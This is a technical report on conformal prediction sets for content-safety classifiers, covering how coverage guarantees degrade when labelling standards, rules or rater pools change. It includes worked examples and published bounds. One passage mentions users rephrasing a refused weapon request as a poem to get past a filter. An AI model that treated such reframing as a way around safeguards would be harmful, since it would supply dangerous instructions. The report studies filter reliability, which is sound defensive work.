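# Posterior drift in safety labels: do coverage guarantees survive when the meaning of "unsafe" changes?

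## Prediction sets and coverage for safety labels

Online platforms and AI companies use safety classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of text is to break a set of rules. A classifier usually returns a single label, "safe" or "unsafe", but it can also return a prediction set, which may contain either label, both or neither. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, builds these sets so that they contain the correct label with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability coverage.

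Suppose a platform built a filter of this kind last year. Its moderators labelled a sample of comments under rules that banned comparing ethnic or religious groups to animals but allowed the same insult against political parties. Its engineers used those labels to tune the filter to 90% coverage. In January the platform extends the ban to political groups, so a comment that calls a party's voters vermin changes from safe to unsafe. The filter still returns {safe} for that comment because neither the comment nor the classifier has changed.

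Written rules do get revised in this way. Karg, in *Would it stay up?*, collects 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules since 2022 and has an AI model apply each version to the same test statements. The statement and the judge stay fixed, so when the verdict changes from one version to the next, Karg attributes the change to the rule. (The verdicts are one model's reading of the rules, and they do not record what the platforms actually removed.)

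### From scores to sets

Most people who use the method use split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present as a short recipe. It starts from a classifier that somebody has already trained, and it needs a score for every pairing of a text x with a label y. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives the label:

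s(x, y) = 1 − p̂(y | x)

A high score means that the label is implausible according to the classifier. To set a threshold, the user takes a calibration set of n labelled examples that were not used to train the classifier. The user computes the score of each example with the label it actually received, sorts the n scores from low to high, and takes the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new text, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q.

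Nine comments are enough to show the mechanics. Let α be 0.2, for a coverage target of 80%.

| Moderators' label | Classifier's probability of "unsafe" | Score of that label |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| safe | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| unsafe | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| safe | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| safe | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| safe | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| safe | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| unsafe | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| unsafe | 0.30 | 0.70 |

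The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60. So a new comment's set includes "unsafe" when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.40, and includes "safe" when that probability is at most 0.60. A comment at 0.15 gets {safe}, and the platform can leave it up without review. One at 0.85 gets {unsafe}, which would justify automatic removal. One at 0.50 gets both labels, and a moderator has to decide.

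The fourth possibility, the empty set, cannot occur at this threshold. It becomes possible when q drops below one half, which happens when the classifier improves. If the classifier had given 0.70 to the unsafe comment it put at 0.40, the eighth score would have been 0.35, and any comment strictly between 0.35 and 0.65 would get no label. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, send both empty and two-label sets to human review, and they interpret an empty set as a sign of an unusual input. That interpretation is too strong with only two labels, because the set is empty simply because the probability is close to one half. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) instead adds the more likely label, so no set is empty. Either policy is workable. For a moderator, an empty set and a two-label set both mean that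 the classifier has not singled out one label.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as with cards from a shuffled deck. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of a new text paired with its correct label. Let k be the rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and assume no two scores are tied.

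1. The prediction set contains the correct label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, where q is the k-th smallest calibration score.
2. That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores.
3. By exchangeability, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1. The probability of the event in step 2 is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α.

If k is larger than n, the user sets q to infinity and every set contains both labels, so the claim holds trivially. In the nine-comment example, the probability is 8/10, which equals the target.

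A poor classifier still reaches its coverage target, but its prediction sets are too large to be useful. The coverage probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and a platform has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates show that coverage for a fixed calibration set follows a Beta distribution, which narrows as the number of calibration examples, n, grows. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. With nine examples and an 80% target, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points.

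Step 3 requires the new text and its correct label, as a pair, to be exchangeable with the calibration pairs, because the score Sₙ₊₁ depends on both. New comments must therefore resemble the old ones and also be labelled the way the moderators labelled those. Suppose the model assigns the vermin comment a probability of 0.35 of being unsafe. Under the December rules, its correct label is "safe", its score is 0.35, and the prediction set {safe} contains that label. Under the January rules, the set is still {safe}, but the correct label is now "unsafe", which the set excludes because its score of 0.65 is above the threshold of 0.60. A change in how likely the same text is to be labelled unsafe is called posterior drift.

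### The harm standard behind a label

A harm standard here means the whole procedure for giving an item a safety label: the written rules, the labelers (people or models) who apply them, and the method for combining their votes. All three have to stay the same for the coverage guarantee to hold. The old standard is the one that produced the calibration labels, and the new standard is the one that applies when the filter runs.

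A safety label also depends on how raters' votes are combined, which is easy to overlook. Civil Comments, a public collection of 1.8 million online comments, records the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) follows the usual practice of counting a comment as toxic when that fraction reaches one half, so a comment that 40% of raters flagged is non-toxic. A platform that used a threshold of one third would call the same comment toxic, even if the rules, the raters and their answers were the same.

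In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) measured how coverage changes when the labels used for evaluation differ from those used for calibration. They used photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. The standard procedure reduces the doctors' opinions to one top diagnosis per image and calibrates on those diagnoses, so its guarantee applies only to them. When the researchers checked the prediction sets against the experts' own annotations instead, coverage fell short of its 72% target by 10% on average, even though the images and doctors were the same. Moderating hate speech is a different task, but moderators also disagree, and a safety team's report of "90% coverage" likewise applies only to labels produced in a particular way.

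### When unsafe items are rare

Even with the standard held fixed, coverage can mislead, because it is an average over all items. A safety team usually cares more about unsafe-class coverage, the probability that the set contains "unsafe" among items whose correct label is unsafe. As Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, note, the average is just the coverage of each class weighted by how common the class is:

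coverage = π × (unsafe-class coverage) + (1 − π) × (safe-class coverage)

where π is the share of unsafe items. Take 10,000 comments of which 200 are unsafe. A filter whose sets contain the correct label for 8,980 of the 9,800 safe comments and for only 20 of the 200 unsafe ones has covered 9,000 in all. It meets a 90% target exactly, with an unsafe-class coverage of 10%.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) rearranges the same identity to show that, when overall coverage equals its target, the shortfall in the rare class equals the surplus in the common class multiplied by the number of common cases per rare case. In the example above, safe comments have a surplus of about 1.6 points and outnumber unsafe ones 49 to 1, which gives the 80-point shortfall for unsafe comments.

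Unsafe content can be far rarer on a real platform. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had three annotators judge each one against Twitter's Hateful Conduct policy at the time. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly one in 345. At that rate, a filter could miss every hateful tweet and still reach 90% coverage by covering 90.26% of the others.

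The identity shows that such a failure is possible, but whether it happens depends on the scores. Scores from the common class mostly determine a single threshold, and a classifier that has seen few unsafe examples tends to give them low probabilities, which puts their scores above that threshold. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov tested this on drug compounds with a 90% coverage target. In predictions of whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier, coverage was 90.2% overall but 64.8% for the minority class. In predictions of toxicity in clinical trials, where only 8% of compounds were toxic, minority coverage was 4.2%. The problem nearly disappeared on a nearly balanced dataset. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 datasets from fields such as credit, medicine and industrial maintenance, where a single threshold covered the rare class 30.5% of the time on average.

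The remedy is a separate threshold for each label. The user sorts the scores of only the unsafe calibration examples, takes the score at rank ⌈(n_unsafe+1)(1−α)⌉ as q_unsafe, and does the same with the safe examples to get q_safe. A new text's set then contains "unsafe" if s(x, unsafe) ≤ q_unsafe and "safe" if s(x, safe) ≤ q_safe. The same proof applies within each class, so each class has coverage of at least 1−α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this as a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates separately within any groups the user defines in advance.

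In moderation, a classwise guarantee for the unsafe class limits how often the filter lets unsafe items through, because an unsafe item that gets the set {safe} counts as a miss for that class. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for checks on identity photographs, where the chance that a true violation gets the "compliant"-only set is at most α. It matters which class receives the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates calibrate a toxicity filter on non-toxic comments alone, so that it flags no more than 10% of them. The filter caught 70% of toxic comments in their test, but the procedure did not control that rate.

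In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, classwise thresholds raised average rare-class coverage to 92.2%, but they also raised the share of cases going to human review from 12.5% to 38.3%. Classwise thresholds also need enough labeled examples of the rare class. The nine-comment example has only three unsafe comments, and ⌈4 × 0.8⌉ = 4 is more than three, so q_unsafe is infinite. Every prediction set then includes "unsafe", and the platform can never approve a comment automatically. For a 90% target, the threshold is finite only with at least nine unsafe examples. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues found, a random sample would need about 3,100 tweets to contain nine hateful ones.

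High coverage in both classes also does not mean that a set with a single label is usually right. With 90% coverage of each class in the 10,000 comments above, as many as 980 safe comments could get the set {unsafe}, compared with at most 180 unsafe comments. In that case, a platform that removed every comment with that set would mostly remove permitted speech.

Classwise thresholds also depend on the harm standard. Han and colleagues state that the calibration scores of a class must be exchangeable with the scores of new items from that class. When the January rules move insults against political parties into the "unsafe" class, that class gains members whose scores may be nothing like those of the old unsafe examples. The platform knows how often its sets contained the correct label under the old standard. It still has to determine how well that figure predicts coverage under the new standard,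 and what it would have to assume or relabel to restore the guarantee.

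## What posterior drift is

How much of the old coverage figure carries over depends on what changed between calibration and deployment. For a text x, let η_old(x) be the probability that x is labeled unsafe under the old standard, and η_new(x) the probability under the new one. These are probabilities because moderators disagree. If a platform sends each comment to one randomly chosen moderator, and 30% of its moderators would flag a particular comment, that comment's posterior probability of being labeled unsafe is 0.30. Posterior drift means that η_old(x) and η_new(x) differ for some of the texts that arrive.

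The standard determines the posterior, and the classifier only estimates it. The vermin comment's posterior might rise from η_old = 0.02 in December to η_new = 0.95 in January, while the classifier's estimate stays at 0.35.

### Other kinds of shift

The probability of a comment and its label is the probability of the comment times the probability of the label given the comment. Covariate shift changes only the first factor. For example, a platform receives more political comments during an election, but its moderators judge each one as they would have before, so η_old = η_new.

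The same probability also splits the other way, into how common each class is and what the items in each class look like. Label shift changes only the class frequencies. Suppose a platform labels a comment unsafe when a later investigation shows that a bot posted it. Bots grow from 2% to 10% of posters and write exactly as they did before. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given text came from a bot are multiplied by the change in the overall odds:

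η_new / (1 − η_new) = [η_old / (1 − η_old)] × [(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.02 / 0.98)]

The last bracket is about 5.4, so a comment with a 20% chance of coming from a bot now has a 58% chance. Every comment's odds grow by the same factor, which changes the posteriors but not the ranking. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, shows that label shift therefore preserves the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one.

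This example works because the label records a fact about the account that the text only partly reveals. But moderators assign most safety labels by reading the text. If their rules stay fixed, a wave of abuse doesn't change how they would judge any single comment, so the wave is covariate shift for these labels, even though the share of unsafe comments rises.

The most general case is unrestricted joint shift, in which both the texts and the posterior may change in any way. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift this broadly and notes that changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, which it calls concept shift, are generally hard to adapt to because their form is unknown. Without some assumption linking η_new to η_old, the old labels do not constrain the new ones.

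To tell which kind of shift has occurred, a platform needs either new labels or knowledge of what it changed. If only the posterior drifts, the incoming comments look the same as before, so monitoring the text won't reveal the drift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which covers estimating how common each class is among unlabelled items, points out that in this setting even label shift and covariate shift can be impossible to tell apart from the data alone.

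### Where the term comes from

The name "posterior drift" appears in work by Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, on training a classifier with labels from one source and using it on another. The definition there is narrower than the one above. It requires the same distribution of texts in both places, and it requires a strictly increasing function φ such that, for every x,

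η_old(x) = φ(η_new(x))

Scott drops the first requirement, keeps the second, and calls the result covariate shift with posterior drift. The mix of comments and their posteriors may both change, but if one comment was more likely than another to be labelled unsafe, it still is. Later authors often use "posterior drift" for any change in the posterior, and this report does the same. It uses "order-preserving drift" for drift that satisfies the equation above.

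The assumption is useful because some decisions depend only on the ranking. Suppose a platform's staff can review 1% of comments and want to catch as many unsafe ones as possible. The best choice is the 1% with the highest posterior, and under order-preserving drift the old and new posteriors pick out the same comments. Scott shows that the platform can find them with old labels and a sample of unlabelled new comments. Coverage is harder, because it also depends on how many unsafe comments lie below the threshold, which the ranking does not reveal. (Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, build a weighted conformal method on the same assumption.)

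Scott notes that composing two increasing functions gives an increasing function. So if a platform revises its rules five times and each revision preserves the order, the overall change preserves it too.

Tasche calls the assumption strong and suspects that it holds less often than one would hope. Whether or not φ is increasing, the assumption requires that two comments with the same old posterior also have the same new one. Two comments that the old standard treated alike and the new standard treats differently are therefore enough to refute it.

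Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, turned posterior drift into a question about the value of old data. They list three situations where it arises: crowdsourcing, where many cheap labels supplement a few from experts; concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and labels changes over time; and data corruption. They assume that both sources agree on which label is more likely for each item, so η_old and η_new always fall on the same side of one half. They then measure how decisive the old labels are with a number γ, the relative signal exponent, for which

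|η_old(x) − ½| ≥ C × |η_new(x) − ½|^γ

where C is a positive constant. A large γ allows the old labels to be close to coin flips on items where the new labels are fairly clear. Cai and Wei prove that, for the best possible method in the worst case, n old labels are worth about n^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) new ones, where d is the number of features and β measures how smoothly η_new varies. With two features, β = 1 and γ = 2, the exponent is 2/3, and a million old labels are worth roughly 10,000 new ones, up to a constant factor. With γ = 1 the exponent is 1, and old labels lose at most a constant factor.

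*A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) extended the result to cases where both posteriors are smooth, and *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) extended the model to numerical outcomes. The assumption that both standards agree on the more likely label is hard to justify for safety labels. It suits crowd workers who are right more often than not, but a platform revises its rules so that some items will get a different label.

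### Six changes to a safety filter's data

The table applies these definitions to changes that a safety team is likely to meet.

| Change | Does the posterior change? | Does the ranking survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter cut-off on the same severity scale | Yes | Yes, if raters are equally unsure about every item |
| A new harm category | Yes, for items in the category | No |
| A rule reversed for one kind of content | Yes, for that content | No |
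| A new rater pool | Usually | Only if both pools order the items alike |
| A reworded harmful request | No | Yes |
| Context added to the item | Only if the input leaves the context out | Not in general, if the input leaves it out |

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 4,000 items, half of them prompts to a language model and half prompts with responses. Annotators graded each item's severity as benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Under the strict standard only benign items are safe, while the loose standard also allows low and moderate ones. Tightening the cut-off from loose to strict relabels a quarter of the items as unsafe, because half the items are benign and the other four grades are equally common.

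Moving the cut-off never reverses the order of two items, but this is still not order-preserving drift in Scott's sense. The strict standard gives low and extreme items the same label, so its labels don't determine which of them the loose standard would allow. An increasing φ is possible only when the labels are partly random, as they are when raters disagree. Suppose raters place comments on a severity scale from 0 to 100, with random errors that follow a logistic curve with a scale of 10 points, and the platform lowers the cut-off from 40 to 20. The log-odds of every comment then rise by 2, so a posterior of 10% becomes 45% and one of 30% becomes 76%. The order is unchanged, but the second comment's posterior has crossed one half, which Cai and Wei's assumption rules out.

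This depends on the errors being equally large for every comment. Suppose a sarcastic comment has an average severity of 30 and raters disagree widely about it (a scale of 20 points), while a plain insult averages 35 and they mostly agree (a scale of 5). With the cut-off at 40, raters flag the sarcastic comment 38% of the time and the insult 27%. Lowering the cut-off to 20 is enough to reverse the ranking, because raters then flag the sarcastic comment 62% of the time and the insult 95%.

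Ding and colleagues also tested existing moderation models, choosing a new threshold for each standard. Even with this adjustment, Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose standard than under the strict one. (F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) This suggests that the model's scores do not track severity well. However, F1 also tends to fall when unsafe items become rarer, and their share drops from a half under the strict standard to a quarter under the loose one, so poor tracking of severity probably does not explain the whole gap.

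Adding a harm category can raise the posterior of some comments and leave others unchanged. Under the December rules, the vermin comment and a comment about soup might both have a posterior of 0.02. In January the vermin comment rises to 0.95 and the soup comment stays at 0.02. No function of the old posterior can produce both new values, because the two comments started with the same one. The ranking changes too, since the vermin comment now scores higher than many borderline insults about ethnic groups that used to rank above it.

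A policy change can reverse the rule for one kind of content. Ding and colleagues mention that X permits consensually produced adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. A platform that switched from the second policy to the first would move adult posts from near the top of its ranking of unsafe content to near the bottom and leave threats where they were. The old filter would then flag posts that the platform now allows. When a platform instead adds a new category of banned content, the old filter lets through posts that are now banned.

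**A new rater pool.** *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) models each rater as perceiving an item's severity in their own way and giving higher scores to items that seem more severe to them. Replacing one pool with another resembles moving the cut-off if the two perceive severity alike and differ only in how readily they call something unsafe, but it can change the order of items by severity if they disagree about which items are worse. The paper does not assume that raters agree on this order, and one of its metrics penalises a rater when items they scored higher are less often unsafe according to a reference, which can be trained raters or the rest of the crowd.

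The order of items by posterior can change even when no rater changes their mind. Suppose group A flags a crude joke 80% of the time and a religious insult 40% of the time, while group B flags the joke 30% of the time and the insult 60%. In a pool that is 90% group A, the joke has a posterior of 75% and the insult 42%. If the platform moves to a contractor whose raters are 90% group B, the posteriors become 35% for the joke and 58% for the insult.

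A user who cannot get instructions for a weapon by asking directly might ask for them as a poem. If the old standard would also have called the poem unsafe, its posterior has not changed, and the only change is that such poems now arrive. This is covariate shift, even if the classifier mistakenly gives the poem a low probability of being unsafe. However, Scott's results require every kind of item that arrives under the new distribution to be possible under the old one, and a calibration set collected before anyone tried poems contains no evidence of how the classifier scores them.

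### Drift depends on what counts as the input

The last row of the table has two answers because the posterior is defined for a particular input. Consider the message "I'm going to kill you". Suppose moderators who see the whole conversation flag it 5% of the time when it comes from a video game chat and 95% of the time when it comes from a quarrel. If the classifier reads only the message, its posterior is an average over the conversations in which the message appears:

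η(message) = Σ P(context | message) × η(message, context)

The posterior is 23% when 20% of these messages come from quarrels, and 59% when 60% do. This change is posterior drift if the input is the message alone. If the input also includes the conversation, it is covariate shift, because the moderators judge each message in its context as before. The same happens if the platform starts showing moderators the conversation when they previously saw only the message. The message alone then has a new posterior, while the message with its conversation is a different input.

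The rater's identity can play the same role as the conversation. Like any extra input, it removes apparent drift only to the extent that it explains why the labels differ. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) used sentences that annotators had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, with about 40% disagreement. One sentence, about how much life shows in old people's appearance, received two ratings of "very positive", two of "somewhat positive" and one of "very negative". A language model that saw only the text predicted an annotator's rating correctly 49.1% of the time. Adding the annotator's demographic profile raised this to 90.5%. On product reviews, adding samples of a reviewer's other writing raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

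A platform could add the current rules to the input, so that every revision would count as covariate shift. This alone would not restore the coverage guarantee, because the old calibration set contains no comments labeled under the new rules.

### Corrected errors or a different question

A platform that changes its labeling standard may describe the change as a correction of past mistakes, which treats the new label as the truth and the old one as a noisy copy. It may instead describe the change as a new definition of "unsafe", in which case each label is correct under its own definition.

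Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that the two descriptions are equivalent as long as nobody restricts the form of the noise. In one direction this is simple. If a and b are the chances that the old process wrongly labelled a truly unsafe and a truly safe comment, both of which may depend on the text, then

η_old(x) = (1 − a(x)) × η_new(x) + b(x) × (1 − η_new(x))

so any pattern of errors produces some pair of posteriors. For the other direction, start with any two posteriors and imagine an old process that ignores the true label and calls the comment unsafe with probability η_old(x). Then a(x) = 1 − η_old(x) and b(x) = η_old(x), and the right-hand side reduces to η_old(x). The vermin comment fits either account. Its December label can be an almost certain error or a correct application of a rule that has since changed.

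Coverage is the same in both accounts because it doesn't depend on why the labels differ. The threshold depends on the texts and their old labels, and coverage under the new standard depends on that threshold and the texts with their new labels.

The reason for the drift affects which assumptions a platform can defend. If the platform replaces hurried crowd workers with trained moderators but keeps the same rules, it can argue that the crowd was right more often than not on most comments, which is close to what Cai and Wei assume. If it bans content it used to allow, that argument fails for the newly banned content.

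## How much coverage a changed standard can cost

If a platform revises its rules but keeps its classifier and threshold, every comment keeps its prediction set and only the labels change. If the mix of incoming comments also stays the same, the loss of coverage depends only on how each comment's posterior changed and which prediction set the comment already had.

### The exact change in coverage

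For a comment with posterior η(x), the probability that its prediction set contains the correct label is:

- η(x) if the set is {unsafe}
- 1 − η(x) if the set is {safe}
- 1 if the set contains both labels
- 0 if the set is empty

Under the new standard, η_new(x) takes the place of η_old(x). Coverage for a comment with the set {unsafe} rises by η_new(x) − η_old(x), and coverage for a comment with the set {safe} falls by the same amount. Nothing changes for the other two kinds of set. Averaging over all comments gives

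change in coverage = E[(η_new(X) − η_old(X)) × 1{C(X) = {unsafe}}] − E[(η_new(X) − η_old(X)) × 1{C(X) = {safe}}]

where C(X) is the prediction set, E is the average over all incoming comments, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

The vermin comment has the prediction set {safe}, and its posterior probability of being unsafe rises from 0.02 to 0.95, so its coverage drops from 98% to 5%. If comments like it make up 1% of traffic, overall coverage falls by 0.93 percentage points.

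A comment whose set contains both labels does not reduce coverage, however its posterior changes. The set contains the correct label under either standard, but if the new standard changes that label, a moderator who reviews the comment under the December rules will choose the wrong one.

### Tightening and loosening a standard

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 comments, 500 are unsafe under the old standard. The filter covers 90% of each class, and every set has exactly one label. So 450 of the unsafe comments have the set {unsafe} and 50 have {safe}, while 8,550 of the 9,500 safe comments have {safe} and 950 have {unsafe}. The filter covers 9,000 comments in all.

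The platform now bans something new, and 500 comments that used to be safe become unsafe. The classifier learned from the old labels and marks only 10% of them unsafe, so 50 have the set {unsafe} and 450 have {safe}. The 50 were errors before and are correct now. The 450 were correct before and are errors now. The formula gives

change in coverage = 50/10,000 − 450/10,000 = −4 percentage points

and overall coverage falls from 90% to 86%. Unsafe-class coverage falls much further. There are now 1,000 unsafe comments, and the sets of only 450 + 50 = 500 of them contain "unsafe", which is 50%.

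Loosening the standard can also lower coverage. Suppose the platform instead lifts a ban, so that 250 of the original 500 unsafe comments become safe, and the classifier marks 90% of those 250 as unsafe. The 225 comments with the set {unsafe} become errors and the 25 with the set {safe} become correct, so coverage falls by 2 percentage points.

| | Old standard | Tighter standard | Looser standard |
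|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe comments | 500 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| Unsafe-class coverage | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe-class coverage | 90% | 90% | 87.9% |
| Unsafe comments with the set {safe} | 50 | 500 | 25 |
| Safe comments with the set {unsafe} | 950 | 900 | 1,175 |

Under the tighter standard, a platform that publishes every {safe} comment without review would let through ten times as many unsafe comments as before. Under the looser one, a platform that removes every {unsafe} comment would take down 225 more permitted comments. Those 225 comments barely change safe-class coverage because the safe class is so large.

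The damage to unsafe-class coverage depends on how many of the unsafe comments are new to the class. If everything that was unsafe stays unsafe, then

new unsafe-class coverage = (1 − λ) × c + λ × m

where c is the old unsafe-class coverage, λ is the share of the new unsafe class that the revision added, and m is the share of those added comments whose sets contain "unsafe". In the example, λ is one half, c is 90% and m is 10%.

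This expression does not include the overall rate of unsafe content, so a revision can halve unsafe-class coverage while overall coverage hardly changes. Suppose a revision doubled the 0.29% share of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found, and a filter with 90% coverage in each class marked 10% of the tweets newly labeled hateful as unsafe. Overall coverage would fall by only 0.23 points, but unsafe-class coverage would drop to about 50%. A safety team that monitored only overall coverage would probably attribute such a small change to chance.

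Overall coverage can even rise. A classifier trained to flag insults against ethnic groups may already flag many insults against political parties because the wording is similar. If it had marked 80% of the 500 newly banned comments unsafe, its sets for those 400 comments would have changed from wrong to correct, and its sets for the other 100 from correct to wrong. Overall coverage would have risen 3 points to 93%, while unsafe-class coverage fell from 90% to 85%.

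Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will produce too little coverage or too much. A platform that has rewritten a rule can tell somewhat more, because it knows whether the new rule is stricter or looser and can look up the prediction sets of comments it knows the rule affects. If the revision only makes comments more likely to be unsafe, all of the lost coverage comes from comments whose prediction set is {safe}.

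### No more than the share of changed labels

Often the platform will not know which comments' labels changed but will have some idea of how many, which is enough to bound the loss of coverage. If a comment has the same label under both standards, its set contains the correct label under both or under neither. Only comments with a changed label can lose coverage, so the loss is at most their share of all comments. In the example, 5% of labels changed and coverage fell by 4 points. It would have fallen by 5 points if all 500 newly banned comments had had the set {safe}.

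When labels are partly random, the formula gives the corresponding bound:

lost coverage ≤ E|η_new(X) − η_old(X)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of labeled comments, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. The distribution of comments alone has not changed, so the difference is largest for the event that a comment is labeled unsafe and its posterior rose, or is labeled safe and its posterior fell. The difference for that event is the average above.

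If a platform estimated this average by having moderators relabel old comments and counting the disagreements, the estimate would be too high, because moderators disagree even when the standard has not changed. If 30% of moderators would flag a comment, two randomly chosen moderators disagree about it 42% of the time. The disagreement rate is still a valid upper bound on lost coverage, but it is loose when the comments are contentious.

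Barber and colleagues prove a more general result, in which every calibration example may come from a different distribution. For independent examples, the loss is at most

(2 / (n+1)) × Σ d_TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁)

where Zᵢ is the i-th calibration comment with its label, Zₙ₊₁ is the new comment with its label, and d_TV is the total variation distance between their distributions. If all the calibration labels come from the old standard and the distance is 5%, this allows a loss of almost 10 points, twice the figure above. The factor of 2 comes from their method of proof, which swaps the new example with a calibration example and so puts two examples out of place. It is unnecessary when all the calibration examples share one distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which uses prediction sets to decide when an optimisation program can stop, includes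 a proof that a total variation distance of ρ then costs at most ρ.

The general version is useful when the calibration labels do not all come from one standard. In an example from Barber and colleagues, which could describe two panels of moderators taking turns, the probability of a positive label alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε. The distributions of any two examples are at most 2ε apart, so coverage is at least 1 − α − 4ε. With ε = 0.01 and a 90% target, that is 86%. The sequence as a whole is very far from exchangeable, since the alternation is detectable with enough data, but the bound depends only on the distances between single examples.

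All these bounds subtract a fixed amount from coverage, which matters most when the target error rate is small, as Barber and colleagues point out for their own result. If a platform promises 99% coverage and 1% of labels change, the error rate can double from 1% to 2%.

#### Tighter bounds from the scores

The share of labels that change can be much larger than the loss of coverage, because some changes cancel. Suppose a platform starts banning 100 comments that the classifier gives a 0.2 probability of being unsafe, and starts permitting 100 others with the same probability. The scores of the first group rise from 0.2 to 0.8, and those of the second fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Although 200 labels have changed, the distribution of scores is the same, so coverage does not change.

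For this reason, Barber and colleagues state their main theorem in terms of scores rather than the data behind them. In *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) replace total variation with a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities that two distributions give to intervals of scores, so it is never larger than total variation. They also call the practical value of such corrections "debatable" for conformal prediction, because a correction is useful only if the two distributions are close, and more calibration data does not bring them closer.

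In *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the scores move. They object that total variation ignores where two score distributions differ, although the change in coverage depends on how they differ at the threshold. They bound this change by √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores and L is the highest density of the old scores. They then split W into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the labels, and train a model to reduce both. On six regression datasets, their prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

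This bound is better suited to numerical outcomes that drift a little everywhere than to a rule change that reverses a few labels. If 5% of comments change from safe to unsafe and the classifier gives each of them a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, their scores jump from 0.05 to 0.95 and W is 0.045. The density of scores between 0 and 1 has a maximum of at least 1, so the bound allows a coverage loss of at least 30 percentage points. A bound based on the share of changed labels allows a loss of only 5 points.

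### Enlarging the sets in advance

So far, the threshold has been the one calibrated on the old labels. A platform that expects some drift can instead raise the threshold beforehand, so that coverage stays on target even in the worst case.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, worked out how far to raise the threshold. The user picks a limit ρ on the distance between the old and new score distributions, and the method takes the highest threshold that any distribution within that limit would need. They prove that this threshold is an ordinary quantile of the old scores at a higher level. The new level depends on α, ρ and the distance measure, but not on the data.

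They measure distance with f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The arithmetic is simplest for total variation, which *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) lists as an option for its own version of the method. The calibration level is then 1 − α + ρ, so with a 90% target and a 5% allowance, the platform calibrates at 95%. A drift within the allowance can lower coverage by at most 5 points, so it stays at or above 90%.

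Raising coverage on the old labels to 95% requires larger sets. In the 10,000-comment example, 1,000 comments originally had sets that missed the old label, so the filter has to give both labels to at least 500 of them. It will also give both labels to comments with similar scores whose single label was right, because their scores do not separate the two groups. So at least an additional 5% of the traffic, and probably a good deal more, goes to moderators.

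When the allowance ρ is as large as the target error rate α, no decisions can be automated. If both are 10%, for example, the level is 100% and every prediction set contains both labels.

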